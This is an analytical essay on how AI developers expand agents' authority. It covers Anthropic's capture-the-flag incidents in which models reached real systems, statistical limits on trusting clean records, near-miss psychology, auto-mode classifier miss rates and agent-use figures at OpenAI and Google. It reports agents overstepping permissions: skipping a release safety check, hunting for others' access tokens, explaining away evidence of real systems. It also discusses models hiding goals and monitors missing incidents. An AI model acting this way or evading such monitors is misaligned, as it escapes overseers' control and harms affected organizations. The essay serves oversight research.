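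The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew. In two of the three incidents, the model couldn't reach its fictional target, looked further and found a real one. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of an organization's live data. The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that the models did not "escape", since the environment was already connected.

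Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. In a later assessment, it added a seventh, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and the problem was discovered about six months after the first one.

Much of this resembles Snook's account. Anthropic had made several choices that were reasonable if the environment was closed. It ran the models without the safeguards in its public products to measure what they could do without them. It set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information, and for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration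 of the environment. As long as a model could solve the exercise inside the environment, an open connection probably made little difference. When it couldn't, safety depended on the connection being closed, much as the F-15 pilots suddenly depended on the AWACS crew.

Evidence of drift is missing. In Snook's theory, drift occurs when people who once followed a rule gradually stop. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, and both could have been there from the first test. In its July and August reports, it doesn't mention an earlier rule that someone should check the connections before each test, or say that such checks became less frequent. There may have been no such rule until August, when Anthropic asked its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation as part of a new set of practices.

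METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, may be able to find out whether the environment had once been closed. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Old configuration files and messages between the two companies could also show this.

Rasmussen's model may fit better, because it allows the safety boundary to move while people keep working the same way. Anthropic started its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 exercises and added harder ones as its models improved. It now says that a test containing only fictional scenarios can look low-risk when it isn't. The same open connection would probably have mattered less with the weaker models of early 2025, so Anthropic might have become less safe without relaxing any of its practices.

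The models' behavior also contributed. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn its strong claims about what they believed. It now thinks they pursued their task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real. Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. When researchers reran parts of its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

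The lead F-15 pilot made a similar mistake. He had heard repeatedly that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone, and he mistook the ones he saw for enemy helicopters. A breakdown between organizations can explain why the pilot and the models had false information, but not why they checked it so little before acting.

A second safeguard adds little protection if it relies on the same false assumption as the first. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught the behavior.

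Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular decided to give these models internet access, so the incidents are weak evidence about staff who expand an agent's authority on purpose. Ruth, the hypothetical engineer who came to leave her agent running overnight, chose each step, but she had no plan, unlike someone who splits an unpopular change into small steps to avoid resistance. Snook's theory would apply to her if other people still relied on the habits she had given up. For instance, the team that runs the company's computing cluster may have set its limits assuming that a person reads each command before it runs. Ruth's credential also works at night, and she has never told the team that an agent is using it.

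## What a long run without incidents shows

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, has run her agent 1,000 times and it has never done any harm. That record is real evidence for trusting it. If the agent caused an incident in one session out of every hundred, the chance of 1,000 clean sessions in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. Ruth can therefore dismiss a rate that high, which she couldn't have done in her first week.

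If a company ignored the evidence from a long run without incidents, its engineers would spend hours reading commands that are nearly always harmless, and would probably read them badly because of approval fatigue. An engineer who no longer checks test commands may have more attention left for a command that deletes data. Tight restrictions would also slow down developers who use agents for security work and safety research. And the company would have to treat a reliable model the same way as an unreliable one.

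A clean record should therefore count for something, and some simple arithmetic shows roughly how much.

### The rule of three

Assume for now that every session has the same probability p of an incident, that sessions are independent of one another, and that Ruth notices every incident. The chance that n sessions all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

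(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Ruth's 1,000 sessions give an upper limit of about 0.3%, or three incidents per thousand sessions. The true rate may be far lower, but her record alone can't show that.

Ruth may also miss incidents. If she notices only a quarter of them, she sees incidents at a rate of p/4. Her record limits p/4 to 0.3%, so p could be as high as 1.2%.

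To work out how likely the agent is to stay out of trouble, Ruth needs a prior, meaning a view of which rates were plausible before she started. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean sessions, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability of no incident in the next session is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. For the next 10,000 sessions it is 1,001/11,001, or about 9%. For the next 1,001 it is 50%, so a clean record gives only an even chance of another clean run of about the same length.

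| Clean sessions so far | Highest rate not ruled out | Same limit if people notice a quarter of incidents | Chance that the next 10,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 91% |

The last column depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior assumes a high incident rate, averaging one incident every two sessions. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, and raises Ruth's 9% to about 30%. Someone with good independent reasons to expect a very low rate would get an even higher figure, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the 1,000 sessions.

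When many people keep such records, some will also have clean ones by luck. If the true rate is 0.3% per session, about 5% of engineers will still get through 1,000 sessions without an incident. At a company with 200 engineers, that is about ten people, and they will probably be the most confident in the agent. Their colleagues may well copy their settings, as Ruth's colleague copied hers.

### Why the next session may differ

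The arithmetic assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, but a new model can suddenly change the incident rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 took somewhat security-sensitive actions, such as using credentials in ways the user hadn't intended, slightly more often than Opus 4.5. Such actions were still very rare, and Opus 4.6 followed instructions more reliably by some measures. But an engineer who relied on a clean record with Opus 4.5 would have been slightly too confident that Opus 4.6 would use credentials only as intended.

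Wider permissions cause a similar problem even if the model stays the same. When Ruth gave her agent access to the shared computing cluster, she had 1,000 clean sessions on her laptop and none on the cluster. She can learn something from the laptop sessions about how well the agent follows instructions, but nothing about how it handles a queue of other people's jobs.

People also tend to give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it. Anthropic observed Claude Mythos Preview taking misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Easy sessions, in which nothing blocks the agent, hardly test for this. A thousand of them might be less informative than twenty in which a login fails or a permission is missing.

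Sessions are also not independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose Ruth's team ran its 1,000 sessions in 20 projects, and whether an agent can do harm depends entirely on the project's setup. The team then has only 20 independent trials, so up to about 14% of projects could be unsafe. Many agents may also run the same model at once, so a flaw in the model can affect all of them.

A record of this size probably won't include rare but very large harms. If an agent destroys something irreplaceable once in 100,000 sessions, there is a 99% chance that it won't happen in Ruth's 1,000 sessions. But at a developer that runs 10,000 sessions a day, it would happen about every ten days. To rule out a rate of one in a million by experience alone, a company would need three million sessions without an incident, and it would have to notice any incident that occurred.

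Finally, a model might behave differently when more is at stake. A model with harmful aims could behave well while people are watching and the possible gains are small, so people would learn little from even a very long record. A model without such aims might also push harder against obstacles when a user stresses how important the task is.

### How many incidents people notice

The assumption that Ruth notices a quarter of incidents is only an example, and the true share is hard to estimate. Anthropic reported in February that its staff are especially inclined to report problems in the first few days with a new model. It also found that when staff reviewed commands by hand, even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task could get past them. It thinks this is probably because almost no review turns up anything malicious, so people become less cautious. A long run without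 incidents can therefore lead staff to check less carefully, a form of automation complacency, which makes the clean record weaker evidence of safety.

Automated monitoring may help. In February, a second model monitored Claude Code for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, checking at least 10% of its code edits and shell commands. Each check also covered the earlier actions in the session, so the total share checked was higher. The second model flagged about 10,000 cases a week, another model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.

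In tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, 98% of another 46, and all of a further 37. It also caught all five real sessions that researchers had edited to include harmful actions. But the rule of three applies to monitors too. Calculated exactly, five out of five is compatible with a monitor that misses up to 45% of such cases, and 37 out of 37 with one that misses up to about 8%. An older model had generated those 37 attacks, and Opus 4.6 might have produced subtler ones. Anthropic also hadn't tested the false-alarm filter, which could have discarded real incidents.

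For some kinds of incident the share that people noticed was zero for a while, as with the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic makes a version of Ruth's inference, which it calls the continuity argument. In February it applied the argument to Opus 4.6, the model its staff then used most. Many people had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models, sometimes for high-stakes work. If any of those models had consistently pursued harmful goals, someone would probably have seen warning signs. Nobody had, which suggests that Anthropic's usual way of building models tends not to produce such goals. Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, so it was very unlikely to have harmful goals either.

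Anthropic's evidence is better than a count of clean sessions because Anthropic also considered whether a model might behave well only during tests. Such a model should act differently in at least some real uses. Anthropic saw no major change between testing, internal use and public use, and the problems users did encounter had generally shown up in tests too. Many researchers inside and outside the company were also looking for harmful goals. If they find none, that is stronger evidence than a lack of complaints from ordinary users.

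Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can use the argument to show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument works only if an earlier model had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs even though people looked hard for them. It doesn't cover sabotage of the training data. It also fails for a model that avoids all detectable misbehavior for months because it can't risk being caught. Anthropic thought such a model very unlikely at the time, because it expected less skillful models to try something similar first and fail visibly.

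Two months later, Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capabilities from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. It still counted the argument as some evidence, since it saw enough continuity in the parts of development that matter most for alignment. The April version also puts more emphasis on Anthropic's view that earlier models couldn't reliably hide harmful goals across heavy use. Their clean record is therefore good evidence about them, but weaker evidence about a successor that might be better at hiding such goals.

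Staff also gave Mythos Preview more autonomy than any earlier model, so both the model and how it was used had changed. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had released, but riskier than its predecessors because it was more capable. For example, if a model misbehaves half as often but does ten times the damage each time, its expected harm is five times as high.

It is also getting harder to tell whether two models are similar enough for the argument to work. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of "Model 2", its unreleased internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the August report, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capabilities index, which he equates with about a month of progress. On a test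 of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The index result suggests that Mythos 5's record should carry over to Model 2 quite well, but the gap on the research test gives much less reason to think so.

thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic relies heavily on the premise that its models can't misbehave covertly. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. thezvi doubts that the company would notice covert misbehavior, given how long it overlooked the open internet connection in those tests. The objection is strong because the evidence was in records that Anthropic already had. In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

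### Near-misses

A record of incidents leaves out events that nearly became incidents, and these can be more informative. Richard Feynman made this point in his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on Challenger. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while some working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the accident couldn't show which estimate was right, since even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. But Feynman argued that if the risk was as high as the engineers thought, troubles and near failures should show up fairly soon. NASA had seen several, including the eroded O-rings.

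People often take near-misses as reassurance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure or a near-miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

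They then tested whether near-misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it. One day, a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels if it came, so driving carried a 38% risk of failure. Half the participants had learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. About 75% of them chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen gave the main figures in a 2011 article in Harvard Business Review.

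Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near-miss group felt safer without necessarily lowering its estimate of the probability. Both groups had seen the same failure data. If a rover keeps surviving storms that should often wreck it, it might be sensible to doubt the 40% figure, but the near-miss group may have felt safer without doubting it. Ruth could likewise quote her classifier's miss rate accurately and still feel that it no longer applied to her.

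How people interpret a near-miss seems to strongly affect how they respond to later risks. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. If a storm weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may focus on having escaped disaster or on how close it came. People who took the reassuring view underestimated the danger next time and made riskier choices, while those who saw how close they had come were more willing to take precautions.

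Expertise may not do much to prevent complacency. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes research on floods and hurricanes in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near-miss.

Staff at AI developers see comparable events whenever a safeguard stops an agent. Suppose a classifier blocks an agent that is searching for someone else's access token. At the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's classifier, about one such action gets through for every five blocked. An engineer who sees the block could reasonably conclude that the safeguard works, but one who also considers the action that got through will probably be slower to grant the next permission.

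The participants in these experiments made brief decisions about rovers and storms, and none were AI developers deciding how far to trust an agent they use every day. The experiments show that a lucky escape can make people bolder without improving their estimate of the risk, but not how often this happens at AI companies or how long the effect lasts.

### Fresh evidence for each new model

One way to avoid these mistakes is to treat earlier successful deployments as "precedent rather than proof", as Barkett and colleagues propose. Each more capable generation of models would need positive evidence of safety that doesn't rely on its predecessors' history. The same principle would apply when a developer rolled out a model in stages. The developer would need evidence of safety before moving to the next stage, instead of assuming it may proceed until someone finds a problem.

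Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* analyzed Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of Mythos Preview wouldn't automatically extend even to similar later models, because small details of training can affect alignment. It expected to redo the analysis whenever a new training run could plausibly change the result.

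The amount of checking required depends mostly on how low an incident rate the company wants to demonstrate. To show that a new model causes incidents in fewer than one session in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 thoroughly checked sessions with no incidents. If each check took ten minutes, that would take 500 hours, which a large developer could easily manage. For a rate of one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 sessions and 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. It would need separate evidence for each substantially different set of permissions. It would also have to work quickly, since Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview appeared only two months apart.

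No developer is likely to observe enough real use to assess the risk of the rarest harms. Simulated tests are faster because researchers can focus on dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to arise. But models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, so a company would still need some evidence from real use.

Delay also carries a safety risk. If Mythos Preview was better aligned than earlier models, as Anthropic believed, making staff wait for it would have kept them on a worse-aligned model for longer. But the older model would have been less capable of serious harm, so it isn't obvious which choice would have been safer.

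Requiring evidence that is completely independent of earlier models also seems too strict. Two models with nearly the same training probably share many habits, so ignoring the old model's record would be wasteful. A company could instead count each old session as a fraction of a new one. If it counted 1,000 old sessions as 100 new ones, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3% on the incident rate instead of 0.3%. The 10% weight is a judgment, and people who want wider access will be tempted to set it too high. The company should therefore choose the weight before the new model arrives, and perhaps set it at zero for actions that nobody can undo.

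Some of the fresh evidence would be easy to gather. According to Anthropic, staff usually take several days or weeks to adopt a new model as their default, and they report problems most readily at the start. During that period, a company could keep permissions narrow and check a large share of sessions, then widen the permissions if the results were good.

### A test for learning and drift

Nobody can directly observe the true rate of rare incidents, so it helps to look at why a team loosens its rules. A team that is learning loosens a rule because it has new evidence about safety, while a team that is drifting does so because a deadline is close or a rival has moved ahead. This part of the test comes from Barkett and colleagues, who suggest comparing the dates of changes to companies' safety policies with the dates of safety findings and competitive events.

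The dates won't always show whether a change was honest or convenient, because a new model typically brings new test results and pressure to use it in the same week. It helps to know what result would have stopped the change, and whether anyone wrote that down beforehand.

The scope of a team's trust in its agents is often easier to check. A team that is learning trusts them only in conditions where it has observed them, so good results on laptops justify more freedom on laptops. A team that is drifting takes the same results as a reason to give agents access to the cluster, let them run overnight or skip review of a new model.

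If a team would withdraw a permission after bad results, and has a practical way to do so, it was probably learning from evidence when it granted the permission. A team that is drifting keeps adding permissions without removing any. Anthropic raised its risk estimate in August, which shows that its assessments can move in both directions, but raising an estimate is easier than taking access away from people who have built their work around it.

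Ruth does badly on all of this. She first left her agent running overnight because a long job was half done, and she relied on her experience with much shorter sessions. She never withdrew the cluster credential. Her agent may still be safe, since people can reach a correct conclusion for poor reasons. But if it became less safe, nothing in the way she works would lead her to tighten its permissions before it did harm.

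## How far developers have widened agent authority

Developers have published figures on how people supervise agents. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which examines how people use Claude Code and the agents that Anthropic's customers build for themselves. Nearly all of its results concern ordinary users. Only two cover Anthropic's own staff, and neither uses the same measure as the results for users.

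### Ordinary users of Claude Code

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. It measured how long the agent worked in each turn, which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It also measured how often users interrupted the agent and how often they used full auto-approve, which lets the agent take every action without asking for consent. The researchers couldn't read users' sessions for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them when a result depended on their content.

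The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may have happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

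Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. Some of the rise in auto-approve may reflect familiarity with the settings rather than trust, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time and newcomers who wanted to give it more freedom had to find the setting first.

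Anthropic could examine only individual actions by customers' own agents, and it sampled nearly a million. A person appeared to have some part in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement, so 73% is probably too high. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

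### Stepping in or letting go

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. Newcomers who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the action instead, while users who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in. Experienced users interrupt more often, which one would not expect if they had simply stopped paying attention.

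This argument is reasonable, but the rise from 5% to 9% supports it less than it seems to. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, and their turns may also contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions by users in general, found that a prompt from a novice typically set off about five agent actions, and one from an expert about 12. If new users resemble these novices and experienced users resemble these experts, new users interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 130, so attention per action would fall slightly with experience. The comparison is rough because the second study rated how well people understood the task, not how long they had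 used the tool.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from people who already had enough help to continue alone. These people were clearly watching the agent, but mostly to get the work done, so they could quickly notice that it was fixing the wrong bug and still miss that it was using a password it wasn't supposed to use.

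The agent also takes on part of the supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps when the agent knows it is unsure. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that wrongly believes it has permission has no reason to ask.

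The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic also infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It supports this with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warns that this isn't directly comparable with how long an agent runs. METR's estimate measures what a model can finish in a test where mistakes have no real consequences, so it is poor evidence of how much a model can safely do unwatched.

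The steady growth could also mean that people carry their trust over from one model to the next. Someone who judged each model on its own record would give a new one less freedom at first, then more as good results came in. Across many users, this might appear as a dip after each release. Anthropic reports no such dips, but small ones could be hidden because people adopt new models at different times and the chart averages over seven days.

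### Who is left after 750 sessions

Auto-approve use may rise with experience partly because users who check every action are more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Twenty approve everything automatically, 80 check every action, and nobody changes their habits. If 50 of the careful users quit because they find the tool too slow or too worrying, 20 of the remaining 50 use auto-approve. The share has doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone coming to trust the agent more.

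Differences in who stayed could explain the whole rise only if people who used auto-approve were about 2.7 times as likely to stay as people who didn't. That is a big difference, so this probably isn't the full explanation. But if they were only 1.5 times as likely to stay, the share using auto-approve would still rise to about 27% without anyone changing their mind.

The most experienced users on Anthropic's curve are unusual. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged at least about five a day. People whose agent deleted something important in the first week are probably rare among them. The most experienced users may therefore have had better luck than average as well as more practice, and their confidence is less informative than you would expect from their number of sessions.

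Following the same users over time would separate changes in their habits from changes in who keeps using the tool. Anthropic could, for instance, check how often users who reached 750 sessions used auto-approve in their first 50. If the rate was already close to 40%, experience changed their habits little.

### Anthropic's own staff

This kind of selection should matter less inside Anthropic, where an engineer who distrusts agents can't easily avoid them. Between August and December 2025, its staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. People should intervene less when an agent needs less help, so the two results together look more like learning than either would alone.

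The success rate and the intervention figure are not directly comparable. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions, so the drop in interventions may have come mostly from easy work. The study reports that success doubled but doesn't give the starting level, and a rise from 10% to 20% would justify much less trust than one from 45% to 90%. Claude itself judged how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded. Anthropic also released new models during these months, so staff were judging a changing set of agents.

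A bigger problem with using success to justify less supervision is that an agent can complete a task even if it does something along the way that nobody would have allowed, such as finding and using someone else's access token. Unless the classifier also checks for such actions, the most worrying sessions can count as evidence for supervising agents less.

### Auto mode as a formal decision

Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes examples of these side effects. Besides the deleted branches and the search for access tokens, it lists an agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Another agent, asked to cancel a user's job, tried to delete the job with the most similar name. When a safety check stopped a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic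 attributes the mistakes to overeagerness, meaning the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. It says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

The log and the finding that users accept 93% of approval prompts are the background to auto mode, in which a classifier handles most approvals instead of the user. Anthropic designed auto mode, tested it and published the results, so it is the clearest case of a developer widening agent authority by formal decision rather than staff and customers drifting into it.

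The 93% acceptance rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive person would also accept 93% of proposed actions if that many were fine. To show inattention, one would need to know what share of the dangerous actions people accept. Anthropic has other evidence that its staff overlook malicious commands when they review by hand, so approval fatigue is probably real, but the acceptance rate can't show how serious it is.

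The classifier works in two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter errs toward blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model re-evaluates the action with reasoning before the final decision. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
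|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool far more pleasant to use by reducing the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from one in 12 to one in 250. But it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic could have kept the stricter filter and accepted more interruptions, though annoyed users might then have turned to the Claude Code option that removes all permission checks. The second stage still trades safety for convenience, and this trade is unusually well documented.

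With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also can't show whether the classifier is better or worse than a person, because they all came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The human reviewer was right about every refused action because the refusals are what put those actions in the test, and the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

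A miss rate also doesn't show how much harm gets through, because that depends on how often agents try something dangerous. If agents did so once in 1,000 sessions, a 17% miss rate would let through about 1.7 dangerous actions a day at a developer running 10,000 sessions a day. If they did so ten times as often, about 17 a day would get through. Anthropic has the log and knows how many sessions its staff run, but it hasn't published a per-session rate.

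Auto mode does much better than Ruth when judged by whether the reasons were about safety, whether trust stayed within what had been tested, and whether anyone could reverse the change. Anthropic gave evidence about both the old safeguard and the new one. Claude Code suspends broad rules such as Ruth's "python" rule, and it stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But Anthropic didn't publish a miss rate that would have stopped the launch. It wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative, which is true, but almost any rate is acceptable compared with no checks at all.

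Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions looks weakest in its scope. The company originally recommended auto mode to people who had been skipping permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It warned against using it in place of careful human review on critical infrastructure. As the default, auto mode now also reaches people who would have read their permission prompts, and the published results can't show whether the change made things safer for them. Anthropic may have had further evidence when it changed the default, and better models may have made dangerous actions rarer. Without such evidence, extending a safeguard from the people it clearly helped to everyone else would be a small case of drift, even though the company decided it openly.

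### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI has published more about how much its staff use agents than about what it lets the agents do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, the typical researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. By November, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put daily use at up to $23,000.

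Before June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours in total than the people in the research organization. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers who did nothing but watch their agents could then have spent, on average, about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. The ratio varied widely between researchers, and a growing number ran four or more agents at once. Someone running that many can't realistically read each action as it happens, so supervision has to rely on automated checks, sandboxes and review of the finished work.

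Still, in the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention doubled from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

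These results are better evidence for trusting agents than a fall in interventions alone, because a task counts only if the agent also succeeded. But they don't support leaving agents alone on everything. In October, agents succeeded without help on about one in three tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team that used these numbers would watch an agent more closely when it wrote serving code than when it monitored a run. But the rates measure only usefulness, and an agent that monitors a run well could still do serious damage if it had permission to stop or restart the run.

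OpenAI's September report also describes a decline in researchers seeking help from colleagues, which may matter for safety. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours some teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI thinks this is because agents are good at solving such problems. This saves everyone time, but a colleague who helps with a broken experiment can also notice that it runs with far too many permissions, while an agent may fix only what it was asked to fix. Fewer people would then see how others set up their agents, which is one way structural secrecy can grow.

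### Google and the share of code that AI writes

On Google DeepMind's official podcast on 19 November 2026, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that agents already control part of the computing power set aside for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) notes that Google didn't disclose how much. This is wider authority than writing code for someone to check, because an agent that allocates computing power also influences which ideas get tested. Kavukcuoglu said the company doesn't intend to give up human supervision completely.

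The number companies publish most readily is the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with engineers reviewing the results. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* reports that by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, and that each engineer's output had risen eightfold.

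A high share of agent-written code doesn't mean that agents have much authority, because an engineer could have an agent write every line and still approve each command and read all the code before using it. The rise in output is better evidence about supervision. If engineers produce eight times as much code and spend the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Keeping attention per line constant would take eight times as much reviewing, and at Anthropic and OpenAI other models already do some of the reviewing.

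Counting the changes that needed a person would come closer to measuring human control, but it could also mislead. Suppose a developer reported that 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12% could be thousands of corrected typos or a few important parts of a training system. The figure also wouldn't show which changes a person reviewed. Someone may have read every change in the 12% before it took effect, or steered a change in the 88% with a single sentence and never looked at the result.

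Some companies also set targets for agent use. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites internal documents from Meta, which aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in the fourth quarter of 2025. Such a target rewards engineers for using agents whether or not the evidence supports doing so. Engineers who are short of the target have a reason to hand over work they would otherwise have kept, even though the target doesn't require them to skip any checks. This is the kind of production pressure Vaughan found at NASA.

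### Figures that are still missing

OpenAI's September report is unusually granular, as Fortune (2026) noted, but OpenAI wrote it to show how quickly AI is speeding up research, so it reports computing costs, experiments and completed tasks. Those numbers would be much the same whether the agents ran in tightly locked sandboxes or with an engineer's full access.

None of these developers appears to have published the share of staff sessions that run on auto-approve. Anthropic gave that share for its users, but for its staff it reported only interventions and success. OpenAI's researchers have said, without giving a number, that a sizable minority of internal users let agents run any Python command. The companies also have not said how long staff typically leave agents alone, how many agents hold credentials for shared systems, how many times per thousand sessions agents exceed their authority,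 or how often a team has taken back a permission.

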